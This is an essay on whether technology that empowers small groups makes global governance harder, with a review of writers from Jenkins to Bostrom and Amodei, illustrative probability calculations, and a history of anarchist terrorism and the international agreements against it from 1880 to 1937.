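# Do empowered small groups make global governance harder? The disruption argument and its evidence

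## The argument in two steps

In global governance, states agree on common rules for problems none of them can solve alone, and try to enforce them. Since at least the 1970s, writers on security have warned that technology is making this harder. As weapons, computers and laboratory methods become cheaper and easier to use, fewer people, with less skill and money, can do harm that once took an army. The fear behind this warning goes back at least to the anarchist bombings that began in the 1880s, and has more recently extended to biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

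The argument has two steps, and each requires its own evidence. The capability claim is that technology reduces the number of people, the skill and the money needed to cause a given amount of harm. The governance claim is that this makes it harder for states to agree on common rules and to make them work. A small group here means anything from one person to a few hundred people acting without a state's resources. Large-scale disruption means harm or disorder that people feel across a whole country or several, whether as deaths, lost money, lost services or political upheaval.

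The capability claim is about how many people it takes to cause a given harm, not how much violence there is in the world. In *Invisible Threats*, an essay on miniature weapons, the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum recalls that Hutu killers murdered 800,000 people in 100 days, mostly with machetes. Killing on that scale without advanced technology took a great many people.

### More needed, harder, easier

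Writers on this question often conflate three claims. The first is that threats from small groups make global governance more necessary, because no government can protect its citizens alone if a few people in one country can hurt people in every other. The second is that these threats make global governance harder to achieve. The third is that they make it easier to achieve, because states that agree on little else now share an enemy.

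A greater need for governance does not imply that governance is harder to achieve. A town with more fires needs a better fire brigade, but the fires may persuade the townspeople to pay for one. Governance can also become easier at one stage and harder at another. Fear may lead every government to sign a treaty that some countries' police forces are too weak to enforce. The governance claim covers both reaching an agreement and making it work, so a fair test has to examine both.

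### Jenkins's forecast of 1975

Brian Jenkins made nearly the whole argument in 1975, in *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War*, a paper for the American research institute RAND. He started from two trends. First, engineers were shrinking guided weapons until one person with little training could carry and fire them. The American Redeye anti-aircraft missile weighed under 30 pounds, and Arab terrorists had already appeared outside Rome airport with a Soviet equivalent. Second, industrial societies were acquiring more fragile targets, such as jumbo jets with 300 passengers, supertankers, gas pipelines and nuclear plants. Jenkins argued that these trends together would give small bands a power to disrupt and destroy that only national armies had held before.

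Jenkins reached the governance claim from a different observation, that open war between states had become expensive and short. The nine conventional conflicts since Korea had lasted nineteen days on average, and most had ended in ceasefires that the major powers encouraged, arranged or imposed. A government with a grievance might therefore pay a terrorist group to fight for it, which would be cheap and deniable. Jenkins warned that such support could prevent effective international cooperation against terrorism. A state sponsor, meaning a government that arms, funds or shelters a group, gains from the group's attacks and so does not want other states to stop it.

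The argument led to two larger predictions. The first was that governments under threat, including democracies, might together turn to authoritarian measures. The second was that the system of states might be in danger, as some countries broke apart and armed movements took seats in international bodies alongside ordinary governments. Jenkins thought that 200 or even 300 independent political communities might exist by the end of the twentieth century. The United Nations now has 193 members, which is near the low end of that range, and armed movements have not become a separate class of member.

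Jenkins hedged these claims more than later writers tend to. Jenkins thought conventional wars would probably go on killing more people than all the world's terrorists, and that the total number of deaths might even fall. Mass killing seldom served terrorists' purposes and could provoke a backlash. There was little evidence that the governments that paid such groups directed their operations. Jenkins also attributed most of the terrorists' successes up to 1975 to publicity. They had alarmed the world and forced governments to negotiate with only submachine guns and dynamite, because television showed each attack to a huge audience. This complicates any test of the capability claim, since an attack can have a large effect without a powerful weapon.

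### Ability and motive

Jenkins's terrorists still needed a factory to make the missile. A quarter of a century later, Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that even this limit would disappear. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had required large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In his view, self-replication made the danger worse because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself, so the harm need not depend on the size of the group that started it.

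The most recent main text is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 26 January 2026. Amodei adds that large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, which rarely occur in the same person. Somebody able to build and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. Somebody who wants to kill strangers in large numbers usually has none of these. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the American post and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, was a rare exception. Amodei argues that an AI model able to coach an ordinary person through a long technical process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist without the virologist's reasons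 to hold back.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone else make. A model may be useful for an attack in principle while almost nobody with bad intentions uses it that way. A biological attack might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It also takes months of careful work, and most of them lack the patience. Amodei answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of September 2001 do plan for years, and that a rare motive has to appear only once.

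Laboratory trials can show how much a tool helps a willing novice, but not how many willing novices there are or how many of them would persist. The debate depends on those numbers, and estimating them requires looking at what people have done with the means already available to them.

### What private power does to governments

If the capability claim is right, governments may struggle to protect their people. In *The Future of Violence*, Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum (2015) argue that a government that can no longer do so loses its legitimacy, because protection is the basis of its claim to obedience. They had networked computers, biotechnology and robotics in mind, and they announced the book with the question "How do you govern a world in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere?" In their account, borders no longer mark the limits of what a state has to fear or of where it needs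 to act.

Wittes and Blum's remedies include more surveillance under legal checks, liability for makers of unsafe software, and wider international policing. They deny that more safety must mean less liberty, and point out that the least free countries are not the most secure. According to Kathryn Urban's review in American University's *Book Review*, they also think that only states have both the power to disrupt attacks and an incentive to cooperate across borders to do it. Urban objects that the book never shows how international policing could go beyond bodies like Interpol, which pass information between national forces and have little power of their own. On this reading, Wittes and Blum make a strong case that the need for governance has grown, but leave open how hard governance will be.

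Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, is gloomier in *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object* (2017). He lists powers that once belonged mainly to states and that private groups can now buy or download: satellite images, encrypted messages, malicious software, drones, and currencies outside any central bank. The same technology strengthens both terrorists and global corporations. Liberal states suffer more from this than authoritarian ones, which worry less about individual rights and treat companies as arms of the government. Danzig fears that if liberal states cannot control destructive technologies, their citizens will demand more authoritarian rule. Jenkins also imagined governments turning authoritarian, but together, which would at least be a kind of cooperation. Danzig instead expects countries to respond to the same technologies in different ways, and those differences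 to raise tension between them. He calls this one of many possible futures and allows that his analysis may be wrong in every respect.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the strictest version of the argument. This version rests on a thought experiment that Bostrom calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

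Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could persuade other physicists not to publish only by telling them why, which would spread it. If a government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the ending Bostrom labels optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids, and anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the other ending, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

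Nothing in the foresight of the 1930s prevented this. Physics happened to make bombs difficult. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some future technology will not be so kind, and that if development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The default condition is the present one, and has three features:

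- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from committing gravely illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

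How easy mass destruction can become before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one success can do. If five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, although a rich organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become a much greater danger. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. One group would be enough to cause that collapse, whereas hundreds would have to succeed with bombs.

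Bostrom therefore thinks that even one state that refused to police its citizens would be unacceptable to all the others. Only policing that catches nearly every attempt during preparation would be enough against such a weapon. In the system Bostrom sketches, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A country might refuse for honourable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but somebody there could still release a pathogen that threatens its neighbours. Bostrom compares such a country, however well run, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, and calls it "a delinquent member of the international community".

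The main objection to total surveillance is that a despot could use it to crush any opposition, and once built it would be very hard to take down. If supporters of a bad ideology captured a world authority strong enough to impose it everywhere, they might never let anyone try an alternative. Bostrom raises these points himself. As a partial answer, he suggests systems that reveal information only when several independent parties consent, but he concedes that how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice is a separate question. If there are good reasons to refuse total surveillance, international agreement will also be harder to reach, because free and orderly countries will refuse as well as rogue ones.

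Bostrom also considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether mass surveillance or strong global governance would be good on balance, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because others have covered them. He would begin with narrower steps, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

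Bostrom's argument is also limited because it assumes weak global governance rather than deriving it from the power of small groups. If his thought experiment succeeds, it shows that easy mass destruction would make governance far more necessary and set a very high standard for it. Whether it would also make states less able to cooperate is a separate question, and Bostrom gives reasons on both sides. A worse danger might stimulate a greater will to act, but negotiations can take decades, and the time between the first clear warning and the last useful moment to act might be days.

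### Four obstacles and a shared fear

The governance claim requires a mechanism that links the new power of small groups to the failures of states. The literature describes four possible mechanisms.

A weakest-link problem arises when a common protection is only as good as its worst participant, so that one failure exposes everyone. Contagious pathogens pose this problem. Many other international problems can be eased without full participation. The climate, for example, benefits if most polluters cut their emissions, even if a few cheat. Firms can be weak links as well as states. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block AI output related to biological weapons, and in some models these filters account for close to 5% of the running cost. No law requires companies to keep such filters, and Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each company gains by dropping them whatever the others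 do, but all end up worse off.

Safe havens are territories whose governments cannot or will not stop a group that attacks others. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) quotes Wittes and Blum on the many countries that "have neither the will nor the means" to monitor cybercrime, prosecute offenders or extradite them. The remedy depends on which is missing. A government that lacks the means may welcome money and training. There are many such governments, and Blum cites an index that put 35 of 194 states on high alert for failure or fragility. But stronger remedies, such as handing part of a country's internal security to outsiders, depart from the usual norms of sovereignty, as a Hoover Institution essay on failed states acknowledges. A government that lacks the will may be sponsoring the group, in which case Jenkins's objection applies in full.

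Governments also face attackers whom they cannot deter or identify. They can watch one another, threaten one another and strike bargains, but Blum argues that they can do little of this with individuals, and that small home-made weapons will let attackers hide where an attack began. In *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, Vilas Dhar makes the same point about AI, arguing that deterrence assumes that threats come one at a time, that there is time to deliberate, and that the victim knows who attacked. Anonymous attacks can also damage relations between governments. A state that cannot tell whether a hacker acted alone or was hired by a rival may suspect the rival either way, and a guilty rival can always blame a lone hacker.

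Lastly, states may respond alone. In Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, an article about the 2015 book, Blum predicts that more governments will pass laws that reach across borders and carry out cross-border operations, including targeted killings. Each operation may make sense to the state that orders it, but together they could weaken the restraint on which common rules depend. As an alternative to a "Wild West", Blum proposes closer cooperation, perhaps with a multinational police force.

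Governments' shared fear of an attack works against all four. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, where treaties already exist, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and cooperation on biological weapons is a remedy that counts directly against the governance claim. A plague would also spread to the country that sheltered its maker. Shared fear should therefore work best where an attack threatens every government alike, and worst where the attackers can choose their victims, because then a sponsor can hope to stay safe. It also helps governments reach agreements more than it helps them enforce those agreements, since a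 frightened government without a working laboratory inspectorate still leaves a gap in enforcement.

### Two illustrative calculations

Some simple arithmetic lies behind both the capability claim and the weakest-link problem. The rates in what follows are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8.2 billion, one in a million is 8,200 people. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the chance that all of them fail in a given year would be 0.9999 to the power of 8,200, or about 44%. That leaves about a 56% chance of at least one successful attack. If each person's chance were 1 in 100,000, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack would be about 8%.

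The lower rate is still dangerous, because it also adds up to about a 56% chance of an attack over ten years. It is also hard to refute. At the higher rate, the chance of a decade without any attack is roughly 1 in 3,600, so ten quiet years would be strong evidence against it. At the lower rate, that chance is 44%, so the same quiet decade would be only weak evidence against it.

To see the weakest-link problem, suppose each of 193 states has a 99% chance of keeping control of some dangerous technology over a given period. The chance that all of them keep control is 0.99^193, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 86%. If each state's reliability rose to 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 18%. Getting that below 5% would require about 99.97% reliability from each state. Losing control doesn't by itself cause an attack, because somebody still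 has to exploit the failure, but the calculation shows why Bostrom asks for near-perfect reliability.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that one person's attempt does not change the odds of anyone else's, and one state's failure does not change the odds of another's. In practice, attackers imitate one another, which bunches attacks together, and police tighten security after the first one. States may also buy the same faulty equipment and fail together. In the extreme case, where either all 193 states fail or none do, the chance of any failure is only 1%.

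States also differ a great deal. If 183 of them have a 99.9% chance of keeping control and the other ten have only an 80% chance, the average is still about 99%, but the chance of at least one failure is about 91%. If those ten also reached 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure would fall to 18%. If the real world is closer to this example than to one with 193 equal states, governance may depend on a few difficult governments rather than on perfect discipline everywhere. That would be a smaller task, unless those governments are sponsors.

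### What to ask of a case

The historical record can test the argument if one puts the same three questions to every case.

Testing the capability claim means comparing the harm a group caused with the number of people, skill and money it had. If a rich organisation with trained scientists caused little harm, that counts against the claim, even if the attack was frightening.

Terrorists act for an audience, as Jenkins observed, and governments are part of that audience. When a cheap attack leads to a war or to years of emergency law, most of the harm may come from the state's response, which could have been different.

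Testing the governance claim requires evidence of whether states found it easier or harder to act together after an attack. This includes whether they signed a treaty, but also which states joined it, which enforced it and which continued to shelter the attackers. A failure to cooperate supports the claim only if the power of small groups helped cause it, since states that were already rivals might have failed anyway.

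## Anarchist bombers and the first conferences against terrorism, 1880–1914

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist, patented dynamite in 1867. Blasting crews had relied on gunpowder, which was weak, and on liquid nitroglycerine, which was powerful but could explode if dropped. Nobel soaked the nitroglycerine into an absorbent earth, making an explosive that workers could carry safely and set off with a detonator. Mines, quarries and railway companies around the world bought dynamite, and revolutionaries could buy or steal it too.

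Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state rather than capture it, became the most notorious users of dynamite. From the late 1870s, some of them preached "propaganda by the deed", the idea that a bombing or an assassination would rouse the poor better than any pamphlet. Such acts needed an audience, and cheap newspapers provided one. The United Nations (UNODC) teaching module *Terrorism in 19th century* lists mass communication, migration and dynamite as aids to terrorism in this period.

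Steamships carried millions of emigrants, including a few assassins. Gaetano Bresci, an Italian who had settled in Paterson, New Jersey, sailed home and shot King Umberto I in July 1900. Newspaper reports of the killing fascinated Leon Czolgosz, a former mill worker in Cleveland, who shot President William McKinley fourteen months later. The historian Jensen (2013) writes in *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses* that no other anarchist helped Czolgosz, who had read about supposed anarchist plots in "some capitalist paper".

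### Cronin's theory of open technologies

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, gives dynamite a central place in *Power to the People* (2019), which Law, Avant and colleagues summarised and criticised in *Roundtable XII-14* (2021). Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as radar and nuclear weapons, from open ones that anybody can buy, copy and adapt. Terrorists adopt open technologies because they are cheap, simple, portable and useful for many purposes, and sometimes because they make good symbols.

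Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents and his own factories, but imitators soon produced as many as 125 varieties. Armies found it too shattering and unstable for artillery, so Irish, Russian and anarchist bombers learned to use it in small devices before soldiers did. Even after a run of accidents and attacks, governments hesitated to restrict a product that mining and railways depended on. Britain eventually passed a law against the criminal use of dynamite in April 1883, while Irish nationalists known as Fenians were bombing its cities, and Germany, Austria and Belgium had done the same by 1886.

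In *The Invention of Terrorism in Europe, Russia, and the United States*, the historian Dietze gives technology a smaller role. Dietze traces terrorism to Felice Orsini, an Italian nationalist who tried to kill the French emperor Napoleon III in 1858, and to John Brown, who raided an American arsenal in 1859 hoping to end slavery. Others copied them, including Abraham Lincoln's assassin. According to the research institute NIAS's summary of the book, the tactic was complete in 1866, a year before Nobel patented dynamite, and later inventions only varied it.

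Both accounts could be right, since Dietze explains where the tactic came from and Cronin explains why it spread. Orsini's attack also gives a rough measure of what dynamite added. His bombs killed eight people and injured 142. One of the worst anarchist attacks of the period, the 1896 bombing of a religious procession in Barcelona, killed twelve and injured more than sixty. Dynamite therefore did not make a single attack much deadlier. But Orsini had needed an elaborate conspiracy, whereas most anarchists worked alone or with a few friends. Jensen attributes fewer than a handful of the hundreds of violent anarchist incidents to large conspiracies. That supports the capability claim, although anarchist doctrine, which rejected leaders and central command, probably contributed too.

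Another historian, Randall Law, objects to the scheme Cronin adopts, which divides modern terrorism into four waves and starts with the anarchists. In the Law and colleagues roundtable, he points out that this omits the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, which the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials waged against Black Americans after the Civil War. Starting with the anarchists' dynamite attacks is bound to make dynamite look important. Law still admires the book and thinks its theory doesn't need the four waves.

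### How many people died

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchist bombs, guns and daggers between 1880 and 1914, excluding Russia. That is fewer than five deaths a year. But between 1894 and 1912, anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs and heads of state or government, more than any other terrorist group has ever killed.

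Dynamite, the period's most famous new weapon, killed none of the seven. In these killings, the most important of the period, the assassins used weapons that had existed for decades or centuries. They stabbed President Sadi Carnot of France and Empress Elisabeth of Austria, and shot Umberto, McKinley, two Spanish prime ministers and one Russian prime minister. Jensen considers daggers and pistols better tools of assassination than bombs, which were more dangerous to bystanders. In 1906, for example, a bomb meant for King Alfonso XIII of Spain missed him and killed people nearby.

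Russia's figures are much higher. Anarchist terrorism did not exist there until the revolution of 1905, when the central state lost control for a time and the country came close to civil war. Attackers murdered about 4,000 people for political reasons in 1906 and 1907 alone. If the historian Anna Geifman's estimates are correct, anarchists committed at least half of those murders. Geifman also holds anarchists responsible for most of the 17,000 people killed or wounded by terrorists in Russia between 1901 and 1916.

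On these estimates, anarchists killed about 1,000 people a year in Russia in 1906 and 1907, some 200 times their average in the rest of the world. Bombers could get dynamite in both places, so it cannot explain the difference. The Russian state could no longer police its streets, and far more people there were willing to kill. Barcelona saw similar violence after the First World War, when anarchist gunmen fought gunmen working for employers and the authorities. The two sides murdered more than 700 people between 1919 and 1923. These were conflicts between large movements, and they provide little evidence of what a small group can do against a working government.

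Outside Russia, fear of the anarchists spread much further than the violence. Newspapers attributed unrelated attacks to a single conspiracy against civilisation, but no such conspiracy existed. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany stayed away from Egypt in 1898 because Italian anarchists lived there. During the 1890s and 1900s, at least thirteen countries passed laws against propaganda by the deed, with heavy penalties for praising anarchist crimes or merely belonging to an anarchist association. The anarchists therefore came closer to causing large-scale disruption than their death toll suggests, but much of the disruption came through the press and parliaments.

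### Failed proposals and police agreements

European governments first tried to organise joint action against revolutionaries in the 1870s, but their attempts over the next two decades failed. Italy, Russia and Britain instead built their own networks of police and informers abroad. Spain proposed a European agreement in December 1893, after anarchists had bombed Barcelona. Jensen blames French and British opposition for its failure. The sociologist Deflem (2005), in *'Wild Beasts Without Nationality'*, reports that the English, Austrian and German authorities showed interest in a joint police organisation that year. Jensen and Deflem differ on Britain's position but agree that the plan failed.

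Pairs of states reached agreements more easily. In the mid-1890s France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the German states made a series of these, promising to watch anarchists and exchange information. Argentina and Italy agreed in 1897 to warn each other when known anarchists set sail. Each agreement needed only two governments that trusted each other, and their police forces already shared methods and professional habits.

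Asylum law was an obstacle to a wider treaty. Most extradition treaties exempted political crimes so that a liberal who had rebelled against an autocrat could find safety abroad, and anarchist assassins could claim the same protection. Britain and Switzerland were proud of sheltering refugees and usually resisted demands to expel anarchists who had broken no local law. Other governments made matters worse by sending their anarchists abroad. Spain emptied its prisons of destitute anarchists, pushed some across its borders and put others on leaky ships to England.

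Some safe havens existed because the authorities were weak or ignorant rather than unwilling. The United States had no national detective bureau before 1910. After Bresci killed Umberto, the police chief of Paterson, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that the town had no anarchists, although it was one of their largest American centres. Anarchists also gathered in Egypt, where each European state policed its own nationals. Most countries did not require passports, and the police had few reliable ways of identifying a stranger.

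### The Rome conference of 1898

On 10 September 1898 Luigi Lucheni, an Italian anarchist, killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland. Austria first proposed an international police league to the Swiss, and at the end of the month Italy invited Europe's governments to a conference in Rome. Fifty-four delegates from 21 countries met there from 24 November to 21 December for the first international conference against terrorism.

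The delegates defined anarchism as any act meant to destroy all social organisation by violent means. This wording was meant to make anarchists easier to extradite. In 1892, lawyers at the Institute of International Law had distinguished between attacks on one state or form of government and attacks on the whole social order. If anarchism belonged to the second kind, governments could treat it as an ordinary crime and extradite anarchists without giving up asylum for everyone else. Critics on the left feared that conservative governments would also use the agreement against socialists and reformers. Jensen thinks these fears proved largely unfounded, though Russia and Germany might have welcomed using the agreement that way.

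The final document committed governments to several kinds of measure:

- New laws would punish the illegal possession of explosives, membership of anarchist groups, anarchist propaganda and help for anarchists.
- Each state would set up an office to watch anarchists and exchange information with the others.
- Police would adopt the *portrait parlé*, or "spoken portrait", a standard way of describing a suspect's features that officers could send by telegraph.
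- States would extradite anyone who tried to kill or kidnap a sovereign or head of state, whatever the political motive. Belgium had introduced this "attentat clause" in 1856.
- Murderers of heads of state would face a mandatory death penalty, and governments would try to limit press coverage of anarchists.

Only Britain refused to sign. The French ambassador later said that the document was not worth the paper it was written on, and several of its recommendations on new laws, expulsion and extradition were never put into practice. But more countries adopted the attentat clause afterwards, and more police forces learned the spoken portrait, which the head of the French detective police promised would take only thirty lessons of two hours each.

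The delegates reached their most useful agreement, which does not appear in the document, at two secret meetings arranged by Sir Howard Vincent, a British delegate who had founded Scotland Yard's detective division. Police officials there agreed to exchange more information. Britain therefore took part in the practical work while refusing the treaty. Vincent claimed that the conference had prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half, but he had an interest in saying so, and a quiet period of that length could have occurred by chance. Jensen nevertheless ranks police cooperation among the conference's main achievements.

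### The St. Petersburg protocol of 1904

The killings of Umberto and McKinley led Russia and Germany to try again. On 14 March 1904 Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria, Denmark and Sweden-Norway signed a secret protocol in St. Petersburg. It set rules for expelling anarchists, required a central anti-anarchist office in each country, and let those offices write to one another without going through diplomats. Spain and Portugal joined in June. Switzerland took part without formally signing, and Luxembourg made a separate agreement with Germany and Russia.

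Italy and the United States did not join the protocol, although anarchists had recently assassinated Italy's king and the American president. Italy objected that expulsion under the protocol could become disguised extradition, contrary to Italian law. It also feared that other countries would send back thousands of Italian anarchists whom it could not legally refuse.

The American reasons were more varied. The United States had long avoided European commitments, its secretary of state disliked the Germans and Russians, and the Senate could not ratify a secret treaty in public session. The country also had no national police force. Congress instead barred foreign anarchists through the Immigration Act of 1903. According to *The Global War on Anarchism* (2015), this set a precedent for exclusion and deportation in place of international cooperation. The law had little direct effect on anarchists,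 since officials used it to exclude or expel only about fifty people before 1919.

France and Britain also declined to sign, though both offered to help other countries' police with anarchist cases. Their absence was a considerable loss to the signatories. Russia's secret police ran their foreign operations from Paris, so they continued to use diplomatic channels and bilateral contacts. Spain's anarchists often crossed into France, but Spain could not use the protocol there or in Italy. Some members also became less willing to cooperate. In 1913 Switzerland stopped delivering expelled Italian anarchists directly to the Italian police, and in early 1914 Sweden, Norway and Portugal insisted on returning to diplomatic channels. The First World War ended the arrangement except among Germany and its allies.

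Jensen cannot identify any attack that the Rome or St. Petersburg agreements stopped, and credits them only with helping to improve intelligence generally. There is better evidence for the effectiveness of Italy's own network of police officers, whom it posted after 1900 to cities from New York to Buenos Aires. In 1906 the Italian police found three bombs near a railway line that the king was about to use. In 1911 they arrested three anarchists who apparently planned to kill him, two of whom had arrived from New York with weapons and explosives.

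This record gives only limited support to the claim that empowered small groups make global governance harder. Each major agreement followed the killing of a ruler, so the attacks made governments more willing to negotiate. The obstacles to cooperation were asylum law, distrust between liberal and autocratic governments, and America's lack of a national police force, all of which would have existed without the attacks. Deflem adds that police forces were becoming more professional and gaining some independence from their governments, so they could cooperate on practical matters while diplomats disagreed. In 1923 police officials founded the forerunner of Interpol without a treaty. It dealt with ordinary crime and so avoided the political disputes that had troubled the earlier efforts.

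### When repression backfired

Spain's response to the Barcelona bombing of 1896 did more lasting damage than the bomb. The police did not know who had thrown it, but the government declared martial law for six months and arrested more than 400 people, including republicans and critics of the Church as well as anarchists. Guards at the fortress of Montjuich beat prisoners, burned them with hot irons and tore out their nails. A military court condemned five men to death after a secret trial, and Jensen is almost certain that all five were innocent. Many historians now suspect a French anarchist who escaped to Argentina of throwing the bomb.

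Reports of the torture won the anarchists sympathy across Europe. In August 1897 Michele Angiolillo, an Italian who had seen a released prisoner's scars, went to Spain and killed the prime minister, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo. The crackdown had also crippled Catalonia's labour unions, through which angry workers might have pursued their demands peacefully.

Italy had followed a similar policy in the 1890s but changed it after Umberto's death. Giovanni Giolitti, the dominant politician of the next decade, tolerated unions and strikes, refused to pass special laws against anarchists, and kept their names and pictures out of the newspapers where possible. Anarchist violence almost disappeared as an issue in Italian politics. In Spain, where torture and military trials continued, anarchists tried to kill the king in 1905, 1906 and 1913 and murdered another prime minister in 1912. Jensen concludes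 from these contrasts that careful intelligence work could reduce terrorism but heavy repression only made it worse.

The comparison is persuasive but not a controlled test, because Italy was richer than Spain and its economy was growing faster. Jensen counts both slow development and poor policing among the causes of Spain's violence. Anarchist attacks in Spain stopped for more than five years after Cánovas's death, which Jensen attributes partly to repression and partly to economic recovery, some pro-labour laws and the shortening of harsh sentences.

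Some police forces even paid informers who went on to carry out attacks. In 1902 Gennaro Rubino, a dismissed informer, used a revolver bought with Italian police money to fire three shots at King Leopold II of Belgium. In Barcelona Joan Rull, another informer, planted bombs and then took payment for helping to find them, until the authorities caught and executed him. Such cases make it harder to separate the harm a small group does from the harm done in response to it.

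### Sarajevo, 1914

No attack by a few people has had larger consequences than the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. The assassins were nationalists rather than anarchists, mostly students from the Young Bosnia movement, who opposed Austrian rule over the South Slavs. Six of them waited along the archduke's route.

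Luck played a large part in the archduke's assassination. According to 1914-1918-online's *Sarajevo Incident*, the first two men did nothing as the cars passed. Nedeljko Čabrinović threw a bomb, which bounced off the roof of the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. The governor refused to call out troops because they lacked suitable dress uniforms. Later that morning the archduke set out to visit the wounded, but nobody had told the driver about the change of route. He took a wrong turn, tried to reverse and stalled in front of Gavrilo Princip, who fired twice with a pistol.

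The six drew partly on a state's resources. Three of them had received money, weapons and basic training in Belgrade from the Black Hand, a secret society that included Serbian officials and army officers (National WWI Museum and Memorial, *June 28, 1914*). According to LibreTexts' *Assassination of Franz Ferdinand*, Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of Serbian military intelligence, was behind the plot, and the four revolvers and six small bombs came from a Serbian state arsenal. Historians still disagree about how far the plot was Serbia's own creation, and recent books by Christopher Clark and John Zametica reach almost opposite conclusions (Myers 2020, *Contradictory Explanations and Elusive Answers*).

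Serbia and Austria-Hungary had both signed the St. Petersburg protocol ten years earlier. That agreement covered anarchists, and it did not stop a Serbian officer from arming Austria-Hungary's enemies. Jenkins's warning about state sponsors therefore fits Sarajevo better than it fits the anarchist campaign.

Whether the assassins caused the First World War depends on what one means by a cause. Without the murders, Austria-Hungary would not have sent Serbia an ultimatum that July, and war might have come later or not at all. Franz Ferdinand had argued against attacking Serbia, so Princip also removed an opponent of war. Those who see the murders as only a trigger emphasise the rivalries, alliances and military plans that turned a Balkan quarrel into a European war within weeks. Austria-Hungary chose to make war on Serbia, Germany promised support, and Russia mobilised, though each government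 could have done otherwise.

A comparison with 1898 favours the second view. Austria-Hungary attended a conference in Rome after an Italian killed its empress that year, but it went to war after Bosnian Serbs killed its heir in 1914. The weapons were simple in both cases. The difference was that in 1914 Austria-Hungary suspected a hostile neighbour of involvement and wanted to weaken it. The Sarajevo assassination shows that a few people can set off an enormous disaster, but it is weak evidence that new technology gave them the power to do so, since a pistol was enough and nearly all of the deaths resulted from government decisions.

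No one can test what would have happened without the 1914 assassination, but in *Hit or Miss* the economists Jones and Olken (2009) estimated the effects of assassinations more generally. They compared successful and failed attempts on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Once an attacker has struck, the leader's survival depends partly on chance, such as the path of a bullet, so researchers can attribute later differences between the two groups to the death itself. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would be misleading, because attempts are more likely in countries already in trouble.

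On average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to lasting moves towards democracy, compared with failed attempts. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. This is good evidence that one person with a weapon can change a country's political course. It does not settle the dispute about 1914, because Franz Ferdinand was an heir rather than a ruler, and an average over 130 years cannot explain one war. Comparing successful with failed attempts also misses any effects they share, which could include governments arresting opponents or distrusting their neighbours.

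### The convention of 1937

In 1934 Croatian nationalists, with support from Mussolini's Italy, organised the murder of King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister Louis Barthou in Marseille. The League of Nations responded by drafting the *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism*, completed in Geneva on 16 November 1937. The convention defined terrorism as criminal acts directed against a state and intended to create terror, and no longer as an anarchist crime against all society. A companion treaty would have created an international criminal court for such cases.

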